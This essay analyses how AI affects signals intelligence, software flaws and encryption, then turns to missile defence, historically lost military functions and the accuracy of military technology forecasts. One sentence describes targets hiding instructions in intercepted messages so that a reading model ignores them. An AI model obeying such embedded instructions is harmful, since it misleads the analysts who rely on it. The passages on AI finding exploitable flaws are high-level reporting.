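Until recently, people had to read any message that mattered. Suppose an agency collects a billion readable messages a day, each 100 words long. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 1,200 of them, so the agency would need more than 800,000 readers to read them all. Software in the 1990s could search for names and words, but only if somebody already knew which ones to look for.

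A language model can read for meaning in most written languages. The billion messages come to about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, reading all of them would cost $13,000 a day. Sorting messages was one of the NSA's main failures in 1999, and at that price a fairly poor country could do it. Collecting the messages would cost more.

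Software that reads every message will still misjudge some of them. If 100 of the billion messages matter, and the software finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the rest, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages will matter. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, the agency needs about 210 analysts, which it can afford. A second, more expensive model could reduce the number of false alarms, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Neither model would be much use against two people who have agreed beforehand to use "the wedding" as code for something else.

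Software that reads intercepted mail also gives the target a new way to interfere. A target who expects a model to read a message can hide instructions in the text telling the model to ignore it, or can write thousands of alarming messages to use up the analysts' time.

### Software flaws, and proofs that there are none

Collection from phones and computers depends on a supply of flaws that the manufacturer has not found. AI is now good at finding them. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried.

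Intelligence agencies can use AI to search for flaws in phones, but so can the manufacturers. Suppose an agency knows of five secret flaws in a phone, and the manufacturer finds and repairs half of all existing flaws each year. After a year there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five still works. If AI lets the manufacturer find and repair 95 per cent a year, the chance falls to 23 per cent. The agency can use AI to find replacements, but it has to keep doing so, and a rival with similar AI will often find the same flaws. That undermines the "nobody but us" policy, because leaving a flaw unrepaired is much riskier when everyone can find it.

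These figures apply only to devices that get updates. An old router in a government office may keep its flaws for ten years, and AI makes them easier to find.

AI can also help prove that software does not contain a particular kind of flaw. A computer checks every step of the proof and rejects any that does not follow, so the AI's mistakes do not end up in the finished proof. When experts wrote these proofs themselves, the work took years. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

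Such proofs can rule out memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each found that these errors cause about 70 per cent of serious security flaws. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. It would not help if the chip was faulty or the user typed a password into a fake website.

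### New weaknesses in old encryption

Shamir's rule was good advice because the mathematics of public-key encryption had mostly withstood attack for fifty years. In 2026 AI began finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude had seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and had found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

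In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). An RSA key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product back into those primes can read the messages. The attacks did not threaten 2048-bit keys, which standards bodies had long since told everyone to adopt.

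On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed a more serious discovery. They said that unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the Internet. They have not published the methods and see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the Internet company Cloudflare, who mentioned a briefing but could not yet give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key encryption.

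Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA, which had tried to slow the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* encryption, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The federal government's deadline had already moved from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems in the first half of 2027.

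The replacement has also come under attack. In November Anthropic shared a new method for a future quantum computer to use against the kind of mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found it far less efficient than existing attacks, which were already hopeless. The cryptographers still expect improvements. They recommend systems that let engineers swap cryptographic methods quickly, and advise combining two that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

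New encryption does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied. The US standards agency, NIST, calls this threat "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026), and the NSA says adversaries are already copying messages for this purpose. Suppose a government finishes replacing its encryption in 2030, and the cables it sent until then have to stay secret for 15 years. An adversary that broke the old encryption at any time before 2045 could read some of those cables while they still needed to be secret. The agencies with the largest archives, including the NSA and GCHQ, would gain most.

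For some years, AI may help interceptors read old traffic and the traffic of governments that are slow to change their encryption. In the longer run it probably helps people protect their communications, because they can replace a broken method and interceptors can't undo the change. This would not hold if AI kept breaking new methods faster than engineers could install them. Nothing so far points to that, but the attack on the post-quantum mathematics came within weeks of the push to adopt it.

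### If phones became very hard to enter

If proofs and faster repairs closed most of the flaws in phones, and post-quantum encryption held, Shamir's rule suggests that the agencies would again bypass these defences.

AI assistants are probably the most promising route for interception. An assistant that answers somebody's email or summarises their messages has to read them in plain text, often on a company's computers. A person can encrypt every conversation end to end and still give all of it to an assistant. The agency would return to serving legal demands on companies, as it did under PRISM, and the advantage would go to the countries where the leading AI companies are based. Some companies may build assistants that run entirely on the phone or leave no record, and foreign governments will have good reason to insist on them.

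Agencies would also rely more on recruiting people who can read the messages, such as those with debts or a grievance. A camera in the room could film a screen even if the device had no software flaw to exploit. These methods work on one target at a time, so interception of chosen targets might survive while bulk interception was lost. An agency could still learn what a particular minister was planning, but it would struggle to search a whole population's messages for people it had never heard of.

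### Knowing what to believe

Interceptors have always had trouble interpreting what they hear. An official who regularly read NSA reports on terrorism told Drogin that intercepts were usually fragments, and that often nobody knew who was speaking. But analysts could generally trust that speakers meant what they said, because the speakers did not know anyone was listening.

Targets have sometimes exploited that trust. In 1944 the Allies had radio operators imitate the traffic of a fictitious army group in south-east England to persuade the Germans that the invasion would come at Calais. The deception took trained people, real transmitters and months of planning. With AI, a government could fill a network with years of invented correspondence between officials, including arguments, mistakes and small talk. A spy who broke in would find the false plans among thousands of harmless documents that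 supported them.

The usual defence against deception is to check one source against another. Suppose a deception has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the checks on any one source. If the target has to fool three independent sources, its chance of success falls below 3 per cent. But if it knows about all three and feeds them a consistent story, the chance may be close to 30 per cent again. AI makes consistent stories easier to produce, so a source is most valuable when the target does not know it exists.

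Cryptography can help an interceptor show that stolen messages are genuine. Mail servers attach digital signatures to the messages they send, and in 2016 outsiders used these to confirm that some of the emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman were authentic. If forging old RSA signatures took less computing, that check could become weaker where servers still use 1024-bit keys. Even an unforgeable signature shows only which server sent a message, and a government planting false documents can sign them with its own keys.

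Words are easier to fake than a tank division. A plan to invade should come with fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and troop trains, which satellites and agents can look for. Analysts will probably give less weight to a single striking document and more to events that would be hard to stage. Intentions are therefore the hardest thing to learn, because there is little to check before a leader has given any orders.

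## Which strategic functions did disappear?

Great powers lost the ability to protect their own people from one another, and no technology has yet restored it. Civilians also lost the ability to wait out an invading army behind city walls. Privateers, coaling stations and horse cavalry disappeared too, but navies and armies found other ways to do most of what these had done. These changes left some states much weaker than others.

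### Missiles that fly over the army

For most of history an army protected civilians by standing between them and the enemy. Schelling pointed out that armies on land tend to run into each other, so each one shields the country behind it until it is beaten.

Before the atomic bomb, bombers could fly over an army, but defenders could wear them down because the bombers had to come back many times to destroy a city. If the defence shoots down a tenth of the bombers on every raid, a force of 1,000 has about 350 left after ten raids. If each bomber carries an atomic bomb, the attacker needs only one raid, and 900 of the 1,000 get through.

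In the 1950s the United States built a network of radars, fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down Soviet bombers. Then the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles, which the network could not intercept, and by the mid-1970s the Americans had dismantled most of the network. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, reasoned that a country that could not stop missiles gained nothing by stopping a small force of bombers.

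Art concluded in 1980 that defence had lost ground to deterrence, and described the change as gradual. The United States went from a nuclear monopoly to superiority and then to rough equality, and it became less safe from attack at each stage.

Whether nuclear weapons eliminated defense as a strategic function depends on how one describes it. If its aim is to keep a rival from devastating the country, deterrence achieves that by other means, and the function was transformed. If defense means limiting the harm once a rival has attacked, it was lost, because no state can do that against a large arsenal. The second description is closer to what governments wanted before 1945, so the change would have mattered to them. Schelling wrote in the 1960s, "We have a Department of Defense but emphasize retaliation." Deterrence works only if the enemy decides to hold back, so it does not protect the population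 from an enemy who is desperate or fires by mistake.

The 1972 treaty on missile defence also forbade the two superpowers to defend their whole territory. The United States left the treaty in 2002 but still has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. Ending the legal ban did not bring the function back, so the main obstacles must be technical and financial.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The programme became Golden Dome, and in May Trump spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). If Golden Dome succeeded, homeland defence would not be a lost function after all.

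The programme's managers have since narrowed its first aim. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects existing equipment, and the second, due by 2035, depends on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

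Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* accurately describes the first stage as "deterring" these attacks. A defence that keeps the president alive for another half-hour supports deterrence by protecting the president's ability to order retaliation, but it leaves most of the population about as exposed to Russia as before.

Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. The CBO estimated the cost of what the president's order asked for, because the Pentagon would not disclose its design. The CBO received its first briefing from the Golden Dome office only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September, according to *Senators question Golden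 Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026).

More than 60 per cent of the CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome pays for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's reasoning. The interceptors have to hit a missile in the three to five minutes while its engines burn, so they must orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometres, where only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. The United States would need 7,800 to keep 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Air drag pulls each interceptor down after about five years, so the country would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years.

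That comes to 780 interceptors for every missile in a salvo, or about $17 billion at the CBO's average price of $22 million. If an enemy's extra missile cost a hypothetical $100 million, including its silo and warheads, the defender would pay about 170 times as much to keep up, assuming the number of interceptors grows in proportion to the salvo. The defense would fail Nitze's cost test by a wide margin.

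Cheaper launches have removed some of the obstacles that stopped similar plans in the 1980s, as FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) notes. Even cheaper launches would help little, because launches already make up less than 5 per cent of the CBO's estimated cost for the orbital layer. Cheaper manufacturing would help more, and AI might make it possible. But the CBO's ratio requires 780 more interceptors for every extra missile, because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. Even at the $100,000 each that Pimpale imagines, those 780 would cost $78 million, while the missile would cost $1 million.

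The harshest technical criticism comes from two physicists, Lamb and Grego, who see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future (*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, 2026). The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, but in their view it has not shown that any of its systems could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The same analysis appears in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), written by a panel they led, and is repeated in *Golden Dome*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Grego has worked. The CBO separately judged that Russia or China could use the missiles they already have to overwhelm the hypothetical system it studied.

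Supporters make a better case for stopping small attacks. In *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (2025), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation argues that China and Russia are building missiles partly to limit America's freedom of action. A thin defence could help preserve that freedom. An enemy that can no longer frighten Washington by firing a few warheads has to fire many or none, and firing many invites full retaliation. Lamb and Grego put a limited coercive strike at about a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. The table compares it with an attack by 1,500 warheads, roughly what Russia could deploy under New START.

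| Share of warheads stopped | Arriving out of 60 | Arriving out of 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30 | 750 |
| 90% | 6 | 150 |
| 99% | fewer than 1 on average | 15 |

Today's interceptors hit 55 per cent of the time, so a 99 per cent chance of hitting each warhead would take six shots. That is 360 interceptors against the small attack and 9,000 against the large one, even if the enemy uses no decoys. These figures are right only if misses are independent, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other five.

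Even the small attack may be too much for the system the CBO priced. Lamb and Grego report an estimate that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles. The orbital interceptors could engage only ten at once, so interceptors on the ground would have to deal with the rest.

Congress may decide the matter before engineers do. Senator Angus King said that coverage of the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be left out. Nearly all the money for Golden Dome has come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority party pass spending alone. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported Guetlein's warning in August that the program would probably end without more reconciliation money. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that work was still continuing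 in November on money from the 2026 budget.

Defence against conventional missiles works much better. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages. If ten out of a hundred ordinary rockets get through, people die but the city survives, whereas ten nuclear warheads may destroy ten cities. Homeland defence therefore no longer works against a large nuclear arsenal, is doubtful against a small one, and still works against conventional attack.

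### Privateers

A privateer was a privately owned warship with a government licence, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships. A court ruled on each capture, and the owners and crew shared the proceeds. Privateering let a country with a small navy raise a fleet quickly at investors' expense. In the War of 1812, American privateers took about 1,300 British ships, several times as many as the US Navy.

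The 1856 Declaration of Paris, which required blockades to be effective, also abolished privateering. Britain had the most merchant ships to lose to privateers, and in exchange for the ban it gave up its claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships. The United States refused to sign because it still expected to need privateers.

Privateering also died out among countries that had not signed the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned it, and this suggests that law was only part of the cause. In the American Civil War the Confederacy licensed privateers, but the Union's blockade made it hard to bring captured ships home, and neutral ports turned them away. Investors soon found running the blockade more profitable. The United States and Spain had not signed the declaration when they went to war in 1898, but neither used privateers. By then a merchant ship with a few guns could not fight a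 steam cruiser and usually could not outrun one. Both governments also had reason to avoid angering neutral traders.

Attacks on enemy trade continued without privateers, and German submarines did far more damage in 1917 than any privateer had done. But states with few warships lost a cheap way to carry out such attacks. Governments gave up privateering largely by agreement, so they could also take it up again. The American constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque, and a bill introduced in 2025 would have allowed them against drug cartels.

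### Walled cities

A fortified city gave people from the surrounding country refuge from an army they could not fight. It protected them while the walls held and the food lasted. That was often long enough, because a besieging army could also run out of food or fall sick.

The refuge was never entirely safe. Schelling recalls that in 52 BC the defenders of Alesia, a town in Gaul, sent out those too old or weak to fight, and Caesar refused to let them through the Roman lines. When the Crusaders broke into Jerusalem in 1099, they massacred the inhabitants.

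By the fifteenth century, cannon could knock down tall medieval walls. Engineers responded with low, thick ramparts and projecting bastions, which kept cities defensible for about another three hundred years. But guns could also fire over a wall. At Veracruz in 1847 the American general Winfield Scott bombarded the city, and after 48 hours foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women and children could leave. Scott refused, counting on their suffering to force a surrender. The city surrendered without an assault, to spare the people its walls could no longer protect.

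Many European cities had already pulled down their walls when German howitzers wrecked the modern forts around Liège in under two weeks in 1914. National armies now defended the frontier, and growing cities wanted the land. Vienna, for example, began replacing its walls with a boulevard in the late 1850s. So in many places, politics and falling demand removed the walls before artillery had tested them. Armies took over the job of protecting townspeople, but missiles would later be able to fly over those armies.

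Kyiv is the closest modern equivalent to a fortified refuge. Its air defences have stopped many Russian missiles, and most of its residents stayed or came back. But the Russian army had left the outskirts by April 2022. In Mariupol, which the Russians surrounded, thousands of civilians died within three months. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, which would save many people from blast and fallout, but nobody can live in a shelter for a season while an army occupies the fields. Civilians now find safety by getting far enough away. Cities no longer serve as refuges anywhere, and artillery and aircraft would have ended that function even without the politics.

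### Coaling stations

A coal-burning warship on a long voyage had to refuel every week or two, and loading the coal took its crew much of a day. A navy that wanted to fight far from home needed guarded stocks of coal along the way. Britain had the best network and could refuse to supply others. The Baltic fleet that Russia sent to fight Japan in 1904 could not use British ports and depended on German coal ships that met it on the route.

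Oil made coaling stations unnecessary because a tanker can pump it through a hose while both ships keep moving, as the US Navy began doing with destroyers in 1917. By 1945 American tankers were keeping carrier fleets at sea off Japan for weeks at a time. The function of supplying a fleet in distant waters had moved from harbours to the open sea, though navies still kept overseas bases for repairs, aircraft and stores.

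The switch from coal to oil left Britain worse off than its rivals because it had excellent steam coal in Wales but almost no oil. In 1914 the government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure a supply. The Royal Navy could still fuel its ships, but Britain had lost much of its power to deny fuel to other navies.

### Horse cavalry

Cavalry scouted for the enemy, hid its own army from enemy scouts, and chased retreating troops. Aircraft took over long-range scouting almost at once. In early September 1914, airmen reported that the German army was turning east of Paris instead of going around it, which helped the Allies prepare their counter-attack on the Marne.

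Pursuit nearly disappeared in western Europe for two decades. Barbed wire and machine guns stopped horsemen on the Western Front, and the first tanks, which moved at walking pace and often broke down, could not replace them. An army that lost a battle could usually fall back and dig in again before the winner caught up. Cavalry could still pursue where defences were thin, as the British and their allies showed in Palestine in September 1918. German armoured divisions restored pursuit in western Europe in 1940 with faster tanks, radios and air support.

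Tanks had restored pursuit by 1940, though an analyst in 1925 could reasonably have called it obsolete. It may have been lost again, since by 2024 drones had made it extremely dangerous to move armoured vehicles in the open near the front in Ukraine. Homeland defence has been missing for more than sixty years, three times as long as pursuit was, and no new method is in sight that would restore it as the tank restored pursuit. That makes a permanent loss more likely but doesn't prove it.

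### Who lost the function

No country can still protect its people from a large nuclear arsenal, but this vulnerability was new mainly for great powers. Belgium could not keep the German army out in 1914 or 1940. Long-range missiles left the United States and the Soviet Union exposed, as small countries had always been to large neighbors.

Meanwhile, some weak states gained strategic capabilities. Japan had one of the world's strongest navies in 1941 but never seriously threatened a city on the American mainland. North Korea is far poorer relative to the United States than Japan was, yet it can now threaten several. Similarly, Iran's attacks in the Strait of Hormuz keep away ships that its navy could never have blockaded.

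A function can also end for one state and continue for others. Russia could not keep Ukraine's ports closed in 2023, while the United States has closed Iran's ports in 2026. Russia's failure in one sea does not show that drones have ended naval blockade for every state.

### What the lost functions have in common

Homeland defence and walled refuges both protected people by putting something in an attacker's way, and both failed once weapons could go over it.

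Both functions also needed almost complete success. A wall with one breach has failed, and so has a shield that lets through one nuclear warhead in a hundred. By contrast, Britain's blockade of Germany worked despite leaking for years, and an intelligence service can miss most of a rival's messages and still learn what it needs. As weapons became more destructive, the share of attacks that a defender could miss without failing shrank faster than defences improved. The defender also had to spend more than the attacker on each further step, so trying harder did not close the gap.

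Two cases are a small sample, and there may be others. A function that governments stopped wanting centuries ago is easy to overlook because it no longer has a ministry or budget.

In both cases, governments found a substitute before the loss became unbearable. National armies replaced city walls, and deterrence replaced national armies. Each substitute protected more people for longer than its predecessor, but it did so from a greater distance and left them with less protection if it failed. People in a walled town could still close the gates after their king's army lost a battle, but civilians have nothing comparable to fall back on if deterrence fails between nuclear powers.

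## How accurate have forecasts of military technology been?

Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting which military technologies would exist in twenty or thirty years, but badly at predicting when they would appear. Nobody knows how accurately they have predicted what a new technology would make useless, because nobody seems to have collected enough of those predictions to check.

An *arrival forecast* might be that swarms of small armed drones will be able to destroy ground vehicles by 2020. An *obsolescence forecast* would be that these drones will make the tank obsolete. Even if the drones arrive on schedule, the tank can still survive, because its future also depends on how tank crews and their commanders respond.

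### Forecasts that a technology will arrive

The best-known test of forecasts of when military technologies will arrive is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They gathered predictions about war in 2020 that were written after the Soviet Union collapsed, taking them from a news magazine, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an Army planning project and a novel. They excluded vague statements and anything nuclear, chemical, biological, purely naval or purely about air operations, which left 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

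Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as having arrived if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. It counted even if no army had bought it in quantity.

The average score was 0.76, which includes part marks for some forecasts and so is not the share that came true. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 per cent) scored at least a half, and 72 (89 per cent) pointed to research that was still active and making progress. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. A stricter definition, counting only scores above a half, gives 73 per cent (59 statements).

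Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. The 38 statements on sensing, electronic warfare, cyber operations and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 proved good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications did. Albright's explanation was that forecasters had a trend to follow, because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967.

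The gap may not be a general rule. In 1976 George Wise sorted old forecasts into 18 fields, and new materials had the best record, with 78 per cent right, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. The median field was 45 per cent right.

Part of the gap in Kott and Perconti's results also comes from forecasters contradicting each other. The worst category, weapons fired at targets in plain view, scored 0.50. Two of its nine statements predicted aircraft armed with powerful lasers and electromagnetic guns, and two others predicted that neither weapon would be available on the ground or in the air. When two statements conflict like this, one is almost bound to be wrong, so these four would average about a half however predictable the technology was.

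Some of the forecasts were also very easy. Soviet tanks could fire laser-guided missiles through their guns in the 1980s, so the laser-guided tank munition already existed when it was forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed such studies for a grant-making foundation and found it hard to learn much from them, partly for this reason. Without a baseline, such as the score of a simple poll or a straight-line trend, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked safe topics. The forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and Kott and Perconti removed the caveats some had attached.

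### The check of 1,055 forecasts

A larger study found forecasts to be much less accurate. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, completed it in 2012 for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to a summary on the website New Space Economy, the analysts took 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 clear enough to assess, and could check 1,055 against later evidence.

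Most forecasting methods beat a random guess, and forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best. Forecasts for the next few years were more accurate than long-range ones. Computers, robots and autonomous systems were easier to forecast than other technologies, though the reason was not clear from the data. An earlier round of the project had checked 310 forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues reported in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that only a forecast's method and how far ahead it looked made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

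In that earlier round, forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. Most of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from differences in scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 looked 25 years ahead, so the event had to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the technology appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because the technology existed by 2020.

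The 2012 study has weaknesses too. The analysts could check only half of the assessable forecasts. The other half may have been less accurate, since it is easier to find evidence that a technology appeared than evidence that it did not. The analysts also could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) later applied much the same method to 435 forecasts for ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. About 35 per cent succeeded. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten. Trend forecasts succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts only 16 per cent, but almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. That report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although American soldiers had carried the bazooka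 since 1942.

| Study | What it checked | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | The technology exists by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead | The event happens close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | The event happens close to the predicted date | 35% |
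| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 | Good and timely, in a panel's judgement | Under 50% |

These percentages leave out technologies that forecasters failed to mention, which Kott and Perconti regard as perhaps the most serious limit of their own study. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) did count omissions. It reviewed STAR21, a US Army forecast published in 1992, by asking the Army's senior scientists to grade 104 topics. Their verdicts were split about evenly among roughly right, too optimistic, wrong and missed altogether, and the overall grade was about C. The most important omission was the World Wide Web. In civilian technology, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) found that only four of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by the magazine *Technology Review* had sales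 above $10 billion, while eight large technologies had never been on its lists.

Trends can be steady even when the weapons behind them change completely. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott plots how much energy a weapon can direct at a target per second, relative to its own weight, for everything from the longbow to the tank. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. The curve keeps rising only because new weapons replace old ones that have stopped improving. Extending it by 30 years gives a fourfold increase, but doesn't show which weapon will provide it or whether armies will still need the weapons it overtakes.

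### Forecasts that a technology will end something

No one seems to have systematically collected forecasts of obsolescence. Kott and Perconti excluded strategic questions. Their sources also contained many predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, and they thought many of these exceptionally good but did not score them. The nearest substitute is historical evidence, and Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, concludes from the Second World War that forecasting a military revolution is extremely hard and may be impossible.

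Forecasts that a technology or method will become obsolete would be harder to score than forecasts that a new one will arrive. Checking whether a laser-guided shell exists is simple, but judging whether large amphibious landings are over requires a definition of "large" and an attempted landing against an enemy. Three famous cases show how much the score depends on such details.

### Jan Bloch on frontal attack and long wars

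Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier who spent years studying modern weapons, set out his forecast of future war in six volumes. The last was translated into English in 1899 as *Is War Now Impossible?* Rifles now fired quickly and accurately, and their powder made almost no smoke, so attackers could not see who was shooting at them. Bloch calculated that 100 men in a trench could stop 400 crossing 300 yards of open ground. He predicted that everyone would therefore dig in, making the next conflict "a great war of entrenchments". He expected that neither side could win quickly, so the war would go on until food and money ran out.

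The generals paid little attention, and the first new evidence seemed to support them. In 1904 and 1905 Japanese infantry stormed Russian trenches in Manchuria and won, despite heavy losses. Many European officers concluded that determined troops could still break through.

Bloch's forecast was right for 1914 to 1917. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, nearly 20,000 British soldiers died, most of them while walking towards German trenches. The war lasted more than four years, hunger did weaken Germany, and four empires fell.

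But Bloch had underestimated how well governments could keep a war economy going, and had not allowed for armies finding other ways to take a defended trench once rows of riflemen could no longer do it. By 1918 gunners could hit trenches without firing ranging shots first, which restored surprise. Small groups of infantry went around strongpoints, and tanks crushed the barbed wire. In March 1918 the Germans advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks, and from August the Allies drove them back until they asked for an armistice.

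Bloch's largest claim was that great powers could no longer settle anything by war without destroying themselves. Several of them came close to doing so in the First World War, but the Allies won in 1918 and dictated terms, so the claim was wrong as a forecast that war had lost its function. If governments had accepted Bloch's argument and kept the peace, as he hoped, the claim would never have been tested.

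### Omar Bradley on amphibious landings

In October 1949 General Omar Bradley, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a congressional committee that large amphibious operations like those in Sicily and Normandy would never happen again. On 15 September 1950 the United States landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army. About 260 ships carried some 70,000 men, and American and South Korean troops retook Seoul within two weeks.

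Bradley predicted an end to large amphibious landings because of the atomic bomb, but writers often leave out that reason. At Normandy, hundreds of ships had to lie off a short stretch of coast for weeks, and a single bomb might have destroyed many of them. North Korea had no atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union had tested its first only weeks before Bradley spoke. The landing at Inchon therefore disproved the prediction as Bradley stated it, but did not test his reasoning. No country has yet tried a large landing against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons.

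Bradley was speaking during a bitter dispute between the armed services over money, and as an Army general he had some interest in the answer. But the US Marine Corps, which existed largely to carry out landings, had reached a similar view three years earlier. Its General Roy Geiger watched the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946 and reported that a few bombs could destroy a landing force of the usual kind. Unlike Bradley, he was asking how to land troops despite that danger. The Marines planned to spread the ships out and carry troops ashore by helicopter, and they formed an experimental squadron in 1947. British marines were the first to use the method, at Port Said in 1956.

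Bradley's forecast looks more accurate if "large" is defined more strictly. Nobody has landed a force as large as the one at Normandy since 1945, although that may be because nobody has needed to.

### Britain's 1957 defence review on manned fighters

In a review published in April 1957, Britain's defence minister, Duncan Sandys, judged that the Royal Air Force was "unlikely to have a requirement" for any fighter more advanced than the supersonic P.1, which was then being tested and became the Lightning. Work on later designs would stop. A smaller fighter force would protect the airfields of Britain's nuclear bombers, and ground-based guided missiles would eventually replace it. People still remember the review for announcing the end of the manned fighter, but its text was more cautious.

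Sandys argued that, because of the hydrogen bomb, there was "no means of providing adequate protection" for the population against a nuclear attack. The government would therefore stop trying to protect it and rely on deterrence, which also saved money and helped to end conscription. That part of the forecast was correct and still is.

The forecast about fighters was wrong. The Lightning served until 1988, and Britain later bought the American Phantom and helped build the Tornado and the Typhoon. Fighters remained useful partly because a pilot can fly alongside an unidentified aircraft, see what it is and escort it away, while a missile can only destroy it. British pilots escorted Soviet aircraft this way throughout the Cold War. Britain also needed fighters for non-nuclear wars overseas. In the Falklands in 1982, the Royal Navy's Sea Harriers shot down about 20 Argentine aircraft in places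 where Britain had no missiles on the ground.

Sandys had good reason to think it was hopeless to use fighters to shoot down nuclear bombers on their way to Britain, but he was wrong to treat this as the only job fighters would have that mattered.

### The battleship

Forecasts that a method will end are sometimes right. In June 1914 Sir Percy Scott, a retired admiral known for improving naval gunnery, wrote to *The Times* that submarines were driving the battleship from the sea as motor vehicles were driving the horse from the road. He wanted the navy to stop building battleships and buy submarines and aircraft.

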